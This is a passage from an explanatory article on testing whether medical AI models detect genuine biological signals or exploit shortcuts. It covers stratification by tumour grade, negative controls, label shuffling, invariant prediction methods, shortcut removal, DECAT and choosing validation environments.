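Confusing microsatellite instability with a BRAF mutation could harm patients, because the two are treated differently. Microsatellite instability is a good sign that immunotherapy will work, while the usual targeted treatment for the most common BRAF mutation combines a drug that blocks BRAF with one that blocks another protein, EGFR. A model could have a high AUC for both features and still lead a doctor to choose the wrong drug for a patient with only one of them.

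The same problem arose with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* contains figures for TP53, a gene mutated in many cancers. The team trained models on endometrial tumours from TCGA, the public archive whose slides Howard and colleagues had used, and tested them on both TCGA and a second archive, CPTAC. The table gives the AUCs of two models built on TITAN, a large network trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports.

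| Model | TCGA, all tumours | TCGA, high grade only | CPTAC, all tumours | CPTAC, high grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several biomarkers together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Another TP53 model had an AUC of 0.70 among high-grade tumours in TCGA, but only 0.36 among high-grade tumours in CPTAC. The team attributed this to a difference between the archives: TP53 mutations were more common in high-grade tumours than in lower-grade ones in TCGA, but less common in CPTAC. That difference can't fully explain the result, because a model that used only grade would have an AUC of 0.50 among tumours of the same grade. Unless the group was too small to give a reliable figure, the model must have used some other feature whose association with the mutation was reversed in CPTAC.

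The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* also compares the AI models with a baseline, predictions from tumour grade alone. For certain biomarkers, the models were just over 80% accurate, while the baseline was around 75% accurate. Since pathologists already grade tumours, the models added only about five percentage points. Kim Branson, a co-author of the study and head of AI at the drug company GSK, said that a model that cannot improve on grade has merely "automated a shortcut".

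### What the reviewers doubted

One reviewer asked whether the problem lay in the team's choice of models, since other researchers had reported good results with models that take several variables into account. The team had originally used two common designs. In response, they added the models built on TITAN, including one that predicted all the biomarkers together, and found the same pattern. The problem is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one design, although a future design might still do better.

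The same reviewer wondered why an oncologist would accept a 90% accurate prediction when a standard laboratory test was available. The team agreed that the models should not replace such tests. They suggested using the models to decide which tumours to test first, or in research on old samples with too little tissue left for testing.

A second reviewer suspected that differences between groups of patients explained the results better than biology. The team replied that age and sex were similar in breast cancer patients with and without the biomarkers, and that race differed at most moderately. They also repeated the analysis using only the 717 White patients. Among them, the AUC for predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors was 0.85 across all grades and 0.66 in grade 1, the lowest, so race could not explain the drop.

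This reviewer also asked whether the models had seen too few examples of each combination of mutations to learn from. The team agreed that separating the mutations would probably take much richer data, but pointed out that existing models had the problem whatever its cause. They declined to develop a better model for the paper because their aim was to evaluate current ones.

The third reviewer, who called the paper excellent, asked how accurate a model must be before it changes patients' care. The team declined to give one number, because the answer depends on how common the mutation is and how much harm a mistake would do. Only this reviewer commented on the revised paper before the journal accepted it, so the file does not show whether the other two found the answers convincing.

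### Why a genuine signal can fail within strata

A drop in accuracy within strata does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Suppose a mutation alters the tissue, a model measures the amount of alteration perfectly on a scale from 1 to 4, and there are no confounders. The tumours are as follows.

| Alteration | With the mutation | Without the mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 |
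| 3 | 70 | 30 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 |

The model's AUC is 0.85. If pathologists call levels 1 and 2 low grade and levels 3 and 4 high grade, the AUC within each grade is only 0.66. Dawood and colleagues reported the same two figures for oestrogen receptors in White patients, yet the invented model has no shortcut.

The AUC falls partly because stratifying by grade leaves a narrower range of cases. A mutated tumour at level 4 is easy to tell from an unmutated one at level 1, but stratifying excludes that pair. More importantly, the mutation affects the model's input partly through grade. Comparing only tumours of the same grade therefore removes much of the mutation's effect, just as matching on symptoms removed much of the effect of COVID-19. Dawood and colleagues themselves described the grade differences between tumours with and without the biomarkers as consistent with genuine biological differences.

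Smaller training sets may also explain some of the drops. In one breast cancer analysis, the team trained a separate model for each grade, and the AUC for TP53 mutations fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. But each of these models had fewer tumours to learn from than the original. Training the original model on an equally small random sample of tumours from all grades would show how much of the fall came from having less data.

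The difference between the two archives is better evidence of confounding. If grade merely mediated the effect of TP53 mutations, mutated tumours should tend to have a higher grade in both archives. They did not, which suggests that the association between mutation and grade depends partly on which patients each archive included.

The objection doesn't undermine the comparison with grade either, because that comparison doesn't depend on what causes what. Even if a mutation raises the grade, a model that detects the mutation only through grade gives the pathologist no information beyond the grade. And a doctor choosing between a BRAF drug and immunotherapy needs to know which feature the tumour has, whatever the causal relation between the two. Testing whether a model can distinguish them requires enough tumours that have one feature without the other. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating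 in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports that the researchers want developers to run stratified analyses and permutation tests before anyone uses such models in routine care.

### Outcomes the signal should not predict

Researchers can stratify or match only on variables they have recorded. To look for unrecorded confounders, they can use a negative control, which is an outcome or input that should show no relation if the claimed explanation is right. Similarly, laboratory scientists run an experiment without its key ingredient. If the effect still appears, something else must have caused it.

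Marc Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) restate the Lipsitch group's two conditions for a negative-control outcome. The exposure under study must not affect it, and it must share the sources of bias that could distort the main result. A negative-control exposure is a variable that cannot affect the outcome but is subject to the same biases. The unreliable end of the mass spectrometry curve in the ovarian cancer study was in effect a negative control.

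An example from vaccine research shows why both conditions matter. Older people vaccinated against flu went to hospital less often during the flu season than unvaccinated older people. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study that also compared admissions before the season, when there was little flu for the vaccine to prevent. The difference was almost the same, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with. Admissions before the season were a good control because general health affects them in much the same way as admissions during the season. Lottery wins would have been a useless control because poor health does not affect them.

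For an AI model, the exposure is the signal. For example, if researchers claim that a pattern in a heart trace indicates a risk of fatal heart rhythms, they can check whether the pattern predicts deaths from other causes equally well.

### Beer, beans and knees

In December 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling published a study that used knee X-rays to predict two striking control outcomes, whether people avoided beer and whether they avoided refried beans. Witherspoon (2025) recounts in *Beer, beans, and medicine* that they used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 people from five clinical sites. When they joined the original study, these people had answered questions about what they ate and drank. Hill and colleagues trained a separate standard image network for each outcome, and the AUCs were 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

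The researchers attributed these results to shortcuts, and the X-rays contained many that a network could use. According to ZME Science, networks could identify the clinical site with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%. They could also estimate the year of the X-ray. Koback, Hill and colleagues had found in an earlier paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed significantly between the sites, so recognising the site would give a network some information about the patient.

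Dartmouth Health reports that the researchers' attempts to remove the shortcuts one at a time were only marginally successful, because the networks learned other hidden patterns instead. This would be expected if site, machine, sex and race all carry overlapping information about diet.

Not all of these shortcuts come from the machine. Knees differ between men and women, so if men and women also differ in how often they drink beer, a network could use anatomy alone to predict beer drinking better than chance. Beer might even affect the knee slightly through body weight. Although no one would suggest that an X-ray can show a dislike of beans, beer is not a perfect negative control.

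The study proves that the images in this collection are connected to the patients' answers in ways that do not depend on any effect of beer or beans on the knee. It does not prove that another model trained on the same X-rays uses those connections. A network that predicts arthritis can detect the narrowed joint, so recognising the clinic may add little to its accuracy. In Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the researchers note that a network's ability to detect such variables "merely establishes potential".

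Researchers also cannot correct an arthritis model's accuracy by subtracting its accuracy at predicting beer drinking, because the clinic might predict beer drinking well and arthritis poorly, or the reverse. A proper control would be an outcome that is related to clinic, machine and sex in the same way as arthritis but is unrelated to the joint. Such outcomes are hard to find, and Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how close a match they will accept and what they will count as a null result.

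*Negative controls* adds that the results can mislead in both directions. A control outcome may show an association because of a measurement error that does not affect the main result. Or it may show no association because two biases cancel out, even though the main result is still biased.

Using many controls makes the conclusion less dependent on any one of them. Bots and colleagues describe a method that Martijn Schuemie and colleagues developed for drug safety research, in which researchers measure the association for dozens of drug-outcome pairs known to be unrelated. The spread of these results shows how strong an association can arise from bias alone. An imaging team could train its network on 50 outcomes that have nothing to do with the organ in the picture. If many of them reached an AUC of 0.73, the same AUC for a proposed biomarker would be weak evidence of a genuine signal. This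 works only if the same kinds of bias affect the proposed biomarker and the 50 controls.

### Shuffling the labels

Researchers can also shuffle the labels to create an outcome unrelated to the patients. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* warns that networks can find chance patterns even in random numbers. To check for this, researchers train a new model on the shuffled labels, measure its accuracy, and repeat the process many times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which the new model is at least as accurate as the model trained on the real labels. If this happens in 3 of 1,000 shuffles, *p* is 0.003.

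Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, adapted this test to a common problem in biology, where a study's thousands of images may come from only a handful of patients, animals or strains of bacteria. If images of the same strain are in both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by recognising the strain, just as it could by recognising a patient's ribs. They therefore shuffled the labels of whole strains, keeping all the images of each strain together. In this method, which they call proof by contradiction, they assume that the labels mean nothing and check whether the model's accuracy contradicts that assumption.

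They tried it on bacteria photographed under a microscope and on *Staphylococcus aureus* measured by Raman spectroscopy, which records how a sample scatters laser light.

| Task | Strains | Accuracy | *p* | Lowest possible *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic resistance, microscope | 10 | 72.0% | 0.312 | 0.004 |
| Two types of cell wall, microscope | 10 | 76.1% | 0.340 | 0.008 |
| Two species, microscope | 9 | 77.0% | 0.048 | 0.008 |
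| Methicillin resistance, Raman | 5 | 80.2% | 0.800 | 0.100 |

The task with the highest accuracy also had the highest *p*-value. There are only ten ways to label two of the five *Staphylococcus* strains resistant, and eight of them gave an accuracy at least as high as the real labels did, so the model was apparently recognising strains rather than resistance.

But having only ten possibilities is also a serious limitation. Even if resistance had clearly changed the spectra, the *p*-value could not have been lower than 0.10, and the usual standard is 0.05. The researchers conclude that the spectra contain no sign of resistance, but it would be safer to conclude that five strains are too few to tell.

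A high *p*-value can also result from a weak model. In another Raman task, grouping bacteria by the antibiotic doctors would choose, a simple network had an accuracy of 75.0% and a *p*-value of 0.105. An improved network was only slightly more accurate, at 77.8%, but its *p*-value was 0.001. Someone who had tried only the simple network might have dismissed a real signal.

The most important limitation of the label-shuffling test is that a shortcut can pass it. Wadduwage and colleagues checked their method on pictures of clothing. They gave one group of categories a red tint and treated it as the real signal. With a strong tint, the *p*-value fell to 0.004, the lowest possible. In medical images, a tint from the scanner used for the ill patients would produce the same result. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with everything in the images, including traces of the scanner, so a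 low *p*-value shows only that the labels are related to something in the images.

Shuffling labels within groups is a partial remedy. In the example of the two hospitals, shuffling the labels of all 2,000 patients would lower the AUC of the model that uses only the hospital to about 0.50, so its real AUC of 0.70 would seem highly significant. If researchers instead shuffle labels only among patients at the same hospital, A still has 400 ill patients and B still has 100. The model's AUC therefore stays at 0.70 after every shuffle, and *p* is 1. A model that had found a sign of the disease itself would do better on the real labels than on these shuffled ones. However, a model could also do better by detecting a difference between two scanners in the same hospital, unless the researchers knew about the scanners and shuffled within those groups too.

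## Testing the signal across hospitals, devices and populations

If nobody recorded which scanner took each image, a difference between two scanners can go unnoticed in every test on the original data. The difference is much more likely to show up at a hospital with different scanners. Researchers should therefore test a model in several environments, meaning hospitals, devices, periods or populations whose data they analyse separately.

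The AUC often changes between environments, but researchers can't tell from either a drop or a stable value whether the signal is genuine. They first have to work out which statistical relation should stay the same if their claim is right. For a diagnostic biomarker, the probability of disease given the signal is the wrong relation to use, even though it is the obvious choice.

### Why a causal relation should survive a change of hospital

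Hospitals differ in their patients, machines and record-keeping. But X-rays pass through air the same way everywhere, so a collapsed lung should produce a dark band at any hospital. The link between pneumonia and a metal token on an X-ray depends on one hospital's equipment and on how common pneumonia is there, which may both differ elsewhere.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical method. An outcome depends on the full set of its direct causes in the same way even when someone interferes with those causes or with other variables, provided that nobody interferes with the outcome itself. This may not hold if you leave out a direct cause or replace it with an indirect one.

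The method, invariant causal prediction, reasons backwards from stability to causes. Write *Y* for the outcome, *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X*<sub>p</sub> for the *p* variables that might cause it, *e* for an environment and *S* for any subset of the variables, including the empty set. The steps are:

1. Choose a set *S* and predict the outcome from it with a linear formula, *Y*<sup>e</sup> = μ + *X*<sub>S</sub><sup>e</sup>γ + ε<sup>e</sup>. Here μ is a constant, γ is the list of weights on the variables in *S*, and ε<sup>e</sup> is the error in environment *e*.
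2. Test whether μ, γ and the distribution of the errors are the same in every environment. A quick version fits one formula to all the data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance everywhere.
3. Reject *S* if the differences are too large to be chance at a significance level α, such as 5%.
4. Repeat this for every possible set. Twenty variables have about a million.
5. Keep only the variables that appear in every set that survived.

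The last step makes the method cautious. The true set of direct causes, *S*\*, survives with a probability of at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, the final answer *Ŝ* can contain only members of *S*\*. So

P(*Ŝ* ⊆ *S*\*) ≥ 1 − α

The chance that the method selects any variable that isn't a direct cause is at most α. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the method can't reject even the empty set and therefore selects no causes.

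### What happens to a diagnostic marker

Suppose narrowed arteries (*X*<sub>1</sub>) damage the heart muscle (*Y*), and damaged muscle leaks a protein into the blood (*X*<sub>2</sub>). In suitable units, the damage equals the narrowing plus a random amount with a variance of 1, and the protein reading equals the damage plus measurement error. The narrowing has a variance of 1 at hospital A and 4 at hospital B. The measurement error has a variance of 1 at A and 2 at B, because B's laboratory is less precise. With unlimited data, the best formulas for estimating the damage would be as follows.

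| Variables used | Formula at A | Formula at B | Error variance at A | Error variance at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Narrowing | *X*<sub>1</sub> | *X*<sub>1</sub> | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Protein | 0.67*X*<sub>2</sub> | 0.71*X*<sub>2</sub> | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| Both | 0.50*X*<sub>1</sub> + 0.50*X*<sub>2</sub> | 0.67*X*<sub>1</sub> + 0.33*X*<sub>2</sub> | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Using no variables gives the same formula at both hospitals, but the error variance differs. Only narrowing alone keeps both the same, so the method selects narrowing as a cause and discards the protein. This correctly identifies what causes the damage, but discarding the protein makes detecting the damage less accurate. Even if B used A's two-variable formula unchanged, the error variance would be 0.75, still below the 1.00 from narrowing alone. A's formula would do worse than narrowing alone only if the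 error variance of B's laboratory were above 3.

Most diagnostic biomarkers, like the protein, are effects of the disease, so a search for direct causes would discard them too. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* describes keeping the outcome's Markov blanket instead. This is a set of variables that, once known, make the others unnecessary for prediction. In the example, it contains both the narrowing and the protein. This approach requires a causal diagram to identify the blanket.

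### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction also needs variables that someone has already defined and measured. A scan consists of pixels, and it makes little sense to ask which pixel causes a disease. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapted the idea to neural networks, which build their own features from the pixels. Their practical version trains a network to minimise

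Σ<sub>e</sub> [ *R*<sup>e</sup>(Φ) + λ · ‖∇<sub>w|w=1</sub> *R*<sup>e</sup>(*w* · Φ)‖² ]

Φ is the network, which turns an image into a score. *R*<sup>e</sup>(Φ) is its average loss in environment *e*, and Σ<sub>e</sub> sums over the environments. The first term alone would be ordinary training. In the second term, *w* is a number that multiplies the score and is fixed at 1. The gradient, ∇, measures how fast the loss in that environment would change if *w* moved away from 1. If scaling the scores up or down would lower the loss at one hospital, the gradient there isn't zero, and its squared size, ‖ ‖², becomes a penalty. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

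Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

A network trained in the usual way was 87.4% accurate in training but 17.1% accurate in the test environment, because it had mostly learned colour. With the penalty, accuracy was 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network given only grey images scored 73.0% in the test. The small difference between 80% and 90% was therefore enough to remove most of the network's reliance on colour, without anyone having to identify colour as the problem.

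However, the two labels were equally common in all three environments, and disease prevalence usually differs between hospitals. The method looks for scores that correspond to the same probability of disease everywhere, and a good diagnostic signal may not do that when prevalence differs.

### What should stay the same in a diagnosis

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at two clinics. At the first, 10% of patients have the disease. Of 10,000 patients, 800 get a true positive result and 900 a false positive one, so the positive predictive value is 47%. At the second clinic, 1% have the disease. Of 10,000 patients there, 80 get a true positive result and 990 a false positive one, so the positive predictive value is 7.5%.

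The test works equally well at both clinics. A positive result is eight times as common in people with the disease as in people without it (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by eight at either clinic. Odds of 1 to 9 at the first clinic become 8 to 9, a 47% chance of disease, and odds of 1 to 99 at the second become 8 to 99, a 7.5% chance.

So when the disease causes the signal, the distribution of the signal given disease status should hold steady. Researchers should compare the model's scores across hospitals separately for ill patients and well patients. They should not expect a given score to mean the same probability of disease everywhere.

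Arjovsky and colleagues raise the issue themselves in an imagined conversation between two students at the end of their paper. One student mentions an X-ray labelled with the result of a tumour biopsy. Predicting that label from the image may be an anticausal problem, in which a model predicts a cause from its effect, so the probability of the label given the image may change between environments. One remedy is to weight the patients before applying the method, so that the disease is equally common in every environment.

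Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, explain how to choose the right comparison. Let *Z* be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the make of scanner, and let *X*(*z*) be the image a patient would have had from scanner *z*. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

for any two scanners *z* and *z*′. In words, the same patient would get the same prediction from either machine. Researchers usually have only one scan per patient and cannot check this directly, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what it implies for ordinary data. The answer depends on the direction of the causal arrow:

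- If the disease causes the features of the image, then *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Among patients with the same disease status, the predictions should have the same distribution on every scanner.
- If the features of the input cause the label, and a common cause links *Z* to the label, then *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*. The predictions should have the same distribution on every scanner overall.

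Comparing overall positive rates between scanners can make a good model look biased by the scanner. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, 40% of whom have the disease, and a fixed scanner for the rest, of whom 10% do. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on both scanners would be positive for 38% of patients on the portable scanner and 17% on the fixed one. Among patients with the disease, however, it would be positive for 80% on either scanner, and among patients without it, for 10%.

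Veitch and colleagues found that the choice between the two conditions also mattered in practice, although they worked with text. In one experiment, they changed the spelling of "the" and "a" in product reviews so that the spelling was linked to the review's score. They then trained models with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. Switching the spelling changed 1.4% of the predicted labels with the penalty that matched the causal direction, and 2.8% at best with the other penalty. On unaltered reviews, the wrong penalty made one set of models more sensitive to the wording they were supposed to ignore.

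Passing the right comparison doesn't prove invariance. The comparison is between whole groups, so a scanner could raise some patients' predictions and lower others' without changing the overall distribution. It also doesn't test how the model would behave on a scanner missing from the data.

Differences in disease severity can also mislead. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives a mathematical example that can be translated into medicine. Suppose ill patients at one hospital have true values of some tissue measurement between 1 and 3, and the scanner adds 1. At a second hospital, the illness is milder and the true values are between 0 and 2, but the scanner adds 2. Both hospitals therefore record values from 2 to 4. If well patients' readings run from −1 to 1 at both hospitals, a cut-off of 1.5 separates ill from well patients perfectly. At a third hospital, ill patients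 have true values between 0 and 2 and the scanner adds nothing, so the same cut-off misses three quarters of them. Comparing patients at the same stage of disease would have exposed the scanners' effect at the first two hospitals.

In prognosis, a signal may be neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome. In the earlier example, a heart scar alters a heart trace now and triggers a fatal rhythm later. If scars are more common at one hospital, both the probability of death given the signal and the distribution of the signal among those who die can differ there. The relation between the scar and the trace should vary less between hospitals, but checking this requires measuring the scar separately.

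### Evidence against simple hopes

Experiments have mostly found little benefit from training models to ignore unstable correlations, even though this should help them at a new hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared training methods on seven image datasets, always testing on an environment absent from the training data. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the methods designed for new environments.

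Later comparisons show a similar pattern. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports accuracy for recognising objects in art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs, which averaged 60.6% with ordinary training and 58.0% with invariant risk minimisation. Another method, SagNet, reached 62.5%, so specialised training can help a little. These results don't rule out a benefit for medical models, but they do show that models trained to be invariant still need to be tested.

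The coloured digits were an unusually favourable case because they had one obvious shortcut, and its strength differed between the training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proved that even in simple linear models the method can fail to remove shortcuts unless there are more environments than shortcut features. A clinical study may not meet this condition, since it may have data from only three hospitals while each scan may carry dozens of traces of how staff took it. The method was meant for new data that differ from the training data, but the paper showed that with more flexible models it can fail badly when the difference is large enough.

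In 2024 Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt examined whether models that use only causes of the outcome transfer better to new environments. They studied 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and education. In every task, a model that used all the available variables was more accurate than one restricted to causes, both in the original environment and in a new one. The causal models also did not lose less accuracy in the new environment.

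The heart example shows how this can happen. The protein's relation to the damage changed between hospitals, but not by enough to cancel out the information it provided. In theory, causal models protect against the worst environment that could arise, but the environments in Nastl and Hardt's data may have been much milder. Their data were also tables of named variables, which contain no scanner noise. Their result is therefore a strong argument against discarding every non-causal variable, but it gives little reason to trust a pattern that might come from the scanner.

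### Testing for a shortcut you already suspect

Researchers who suspect a particular shortcut can change how much a network relies on it and watch the effect. In 2023 Alexander Brown and colleagues proposed one such method, called shortcut testing. They trained networks to predict a disease and the patient's age from the same internal features, and varied the training so that these features contained more or less information about age. They then checked whether the performance gap between age groups changed with that information. If it does, age is probably acting as a shortcut.

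This goes further than showing that a network's features contain age. Brown and colleagues applied the method to X-rays and photographs of skin, and found cases where a shortcut did not explain a model's unequal performance. In those cases, removing information about age would not have fixed the unequal performance and might have discarded something useful, since age affects the risk of many diseases.

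*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compared ways of removing a known shortcut. In one task, networks learned to detect fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) from X-rays selected so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them. In the other, networks learned to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was a faint artificial filter.

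Feature disentanglement splits a network's internal representation into two parts, one for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. Rebalancing is a simpler method that shows the network rare combinations more often, such as ill patients of the sex less often ill in the training data. The table gives AUCs on test images in which the shortcut was unrelated to the disease (balanced) or had the opposite relation to it (reversed).

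| Training method | Effusion, balanced | Effusion, reversed | Drusen, balanced | Drusen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Disentanglement by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Both together | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Distance correlation, one measure of dependence, barely helped with effusion on its own. Adding it to rebalancing improved the effusion AUC by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. A measure based on mutual information matched the combined method on effusion without rebalancing, but training took 52 minutes instead of 3.

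The methods differ more clearly in their internal features than in their AUCs. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the disease part of the representation with 67% accuracy. Adding distance correlation reduced this to 54%, close to chance. The difference might matter at a hospital where sex and disease are linked in a new way, though the benchmark did not include one.

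All these methods need a label for the shortcut, so they cannot remove one that nobody has thought of. They also helped less when the shortcut was only moderately related to the disease in the training data.

The benefits of removing a known shortcut may not carry over to new sites. In 2024 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues studied models for X-rays, skin photographs and eye images, including chest X-rays from six collections around the world. The models used demographic shortcuts, and correcting for these made them fairer on data like those used in training. But the models that best balanced accuracy and fairness on such data often weren't the best at new sites. Models whose features contained less demographic information tended to be fairer at the new sites. A hospital therefore can't rely on a developer's fairness results and has to check the model on its own patients.

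### DECAT and the indeterminate verdict

A newer approach tries to detect confounding without knowing the confounder. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026) introduced DECAT (Diagnostic Evaluation of Cross-modal Alignment and Transfer) in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* DECAT compares two kinds of measurement from the same tumour, such as a stained slide and its gene activity. A signal that appears in both is more likely to reflect biology than to come from a quirk of the slide scanner.

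DECAT checks transfer and stability on separate groups of patients. For transfer, it trains a simple predictor on each of two groups and checks whether the two predictors rank the patients in a third group in a similar order. For stability, it tests whether the distributions of scores in two outside groups differ by more than random assignment of patients to those groups would produce. It then gives one of five verdicts.

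| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Shared signal | The two measurements agree, and the signal transfers and is stable |
| Modality-specific signal | The signal transfers and is stable, but comes from one measurement only |
| Spurious signal | The signal transfers, but the scores shift between groups |
| No signal | Predictions are no better than with shuffled labels |
| Indeterminate | The results fit none of the other verdicts |

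Steiner and colleagues tested DECAT on 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer from TCGA, the public tumour archive. One task was to predict from a slide whether a tumour had many mutations. Some types of cancer are much more likely than others to have many mutations, so a model can do well by recognising the type. The AUC was 0.24 lower within cancer types than across all of them. DECAT flagged the signal as spurious without using the cancer types, once the researchers had made patients with highly mutated tumours a large enough share of one outside group.

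The stability check has a weakness because it doesn't compare patients with the same outcome. The groups may differ in outcome, just as more patients tested positive on the portable scanner. A group with more highly mutated tumours should have higher scores even if the signal is genuine. A "spurious" verdict in this experiment therefore shows only that the scores depend on who is in the group, not that a confounder is responsible.

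Some evidence suggests that the flags mean more than that. The researchers applied the stability and transfer checks to five slide-reading networks and 16 cancer genes. Within each network, the genes that DECAT flagged most often were usually those whose AUC fell most within cancer types, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94. But a mutation that is easy to predict across all cancers might score highly on both measures for that reason alone.

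The indeterminate verdict is useful because the alternative is often a confident mistake. The researchers simulated data in which several sources of signal were so mixed that "indeterminate" was the only correct verdict. DECAT returned it in 90% to 95% of cases for networks that separate shared information from information specific to one measurement, but gave a confident, wrong verdict in more than 90% of cases for networks that combine the two. The drawback of this caution is that users often get no answer. On the real tumours, 51% to 69% of the verdicts for one family of separating networks were indeterminate.

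DECAT also can't find a confounder that is the same in all the groups. In simulations where the difference between the outside groups was unrelated to the confounder, it correctly identified confounding only 4% to 5% of the time. When an artefact had blended into the biological features, it did so 5% to 20% of the time, even though the groups differed in the artefact.

### Two ways the test can go wrong

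Testing a model at more hospitals will not expose a shortcut that they all share, such as chest drains. If every hospital puts a drain into 80% of its patients with a collapsed lung before taking the archived X-ray, a model that detects only drains will have a sensitivity of 80% at each one. Adding a hundred more hospitals would only make the result look more convincing.

The opposite error is to reject a genuine signal because a device has removed the detail that carries it. If a model responds to a fine texture in the heart muscle, a scanner that smooths its images could reduce the AUC to 0.5 even though the texture is still present in the patient's heart. Heart traces can also lose brief, faint features if a recorder samples the voltage too rarely or filters it too strongly.

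Researchers can investigate such a failure by applying the new scanner's smoothing to the original images. If the AUC falls about as much as it did on the new scanner, loss of detail probably explains the result. This doesn't prove that the signal is genuine, because smoothing would also remove the original scanner's noise pattern. A better test is to use a third scanner, from another manufacturer, that preserves fine detail but has different noise. The model should still detect the signal there if it comes from the tissue, but not if it comes from the first scanner's noise.

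Even if a signal is genuine, a model that relies on it can't be used on machines where the signal fails. The developer would have to state which devices the model works on, and a hospital with other equipment would have no reason to buy it.

### Choosing environments that would expose the confounder

Testing at more hospitals helps only if they differ along the causal path that researchers are worried about. Researchers should identify that path in the causal diagram and look for environments where it is absent, weaker or reversed. Reversal can be especially informative, as the effusion experiment shows. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.79 on both the standard and balanced test sets, and its reliance on sex became unmistakable only on the reversed set, where its AUC was 0.46.

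| Suspected shortcut | Environment that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Portable scanners for the sickest patients | A hospital that uses portable scanners for nearly everyone |
| Chest drains | X-rays from any hospital, taken before treatment |
| The scanner's noise or software | The same hospital just before and after it replaced the machine |
| One laboratory's handling of samples | Samples split between two laboratories |
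| A link between age and disease created by recruitment | A study that recruited people of all ages in the same way |

Testing a signal works better when only one thing changes at a time. If a new hospital has different scanners, younger patients and a looser definition of pneumonia, any of these could cause a fall in performance. If a hospital replaces its scanners but keeps the same patients and the same way of diagnosing them, it is much easier to isolate the effect of the scanners.

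Researchers with data from only one hospital can sometimes split the data into environments. Splitting at random doesn't help, because the groups then differ only by chance. Peters and colleagues show that, for their method, the variable used to split the data must not be an effect of the outcome. The year of the scan or the patient's home district would usually meet this condition. Admission to intensive care would violate it because the disease affects who is admitted, and splitting patients that way can create or destroy correlations.

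Each environment also needs enough ill patients. With 40, an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so a hospital where the true sensitivity was 70% might look no different from one where it was 80%. With 400, the margin is about 4 points. A small study that finds no significant difference between hospitals has therefore not shown that the signal is stable. Before looking at the results, researchers should decide how large a difference would matter to patients, then include enough ill patients to rule out a difference that large.

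## Finding out what the model responds to and measuring it directly

A model can keep its accuracy at several hospitals while nobody knows which pattern it uses. If researchers can identify the pattern and measure it without the model, other laboratories can check it as they would any other biomarker. This takes five steps:

1. Locate the part of the data that affects the prediction.
2. Alter that part and see whether the prediction changes.
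3. Name the feature, in words specific enough to prove wrong.
4. Measure the feature with a formula or a simple program, without using the model.
5. Test the measurement on new patients.

Researchers can find out which features a model uses by altering the data, and whether a feature is related to the outcome by measuring it in patients. They need both methods because a model may respond to a medically meaningless feature, and a real difference between patients may play no part in the model's predictions.

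### Why a heatmap is rarely enough

A heatmap helps only with the first step, and some heatmaps don't help with that either. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers and found that several popular methods still produced almost the same heatmaps. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture, so their heatmaps could not show what a network had learned.

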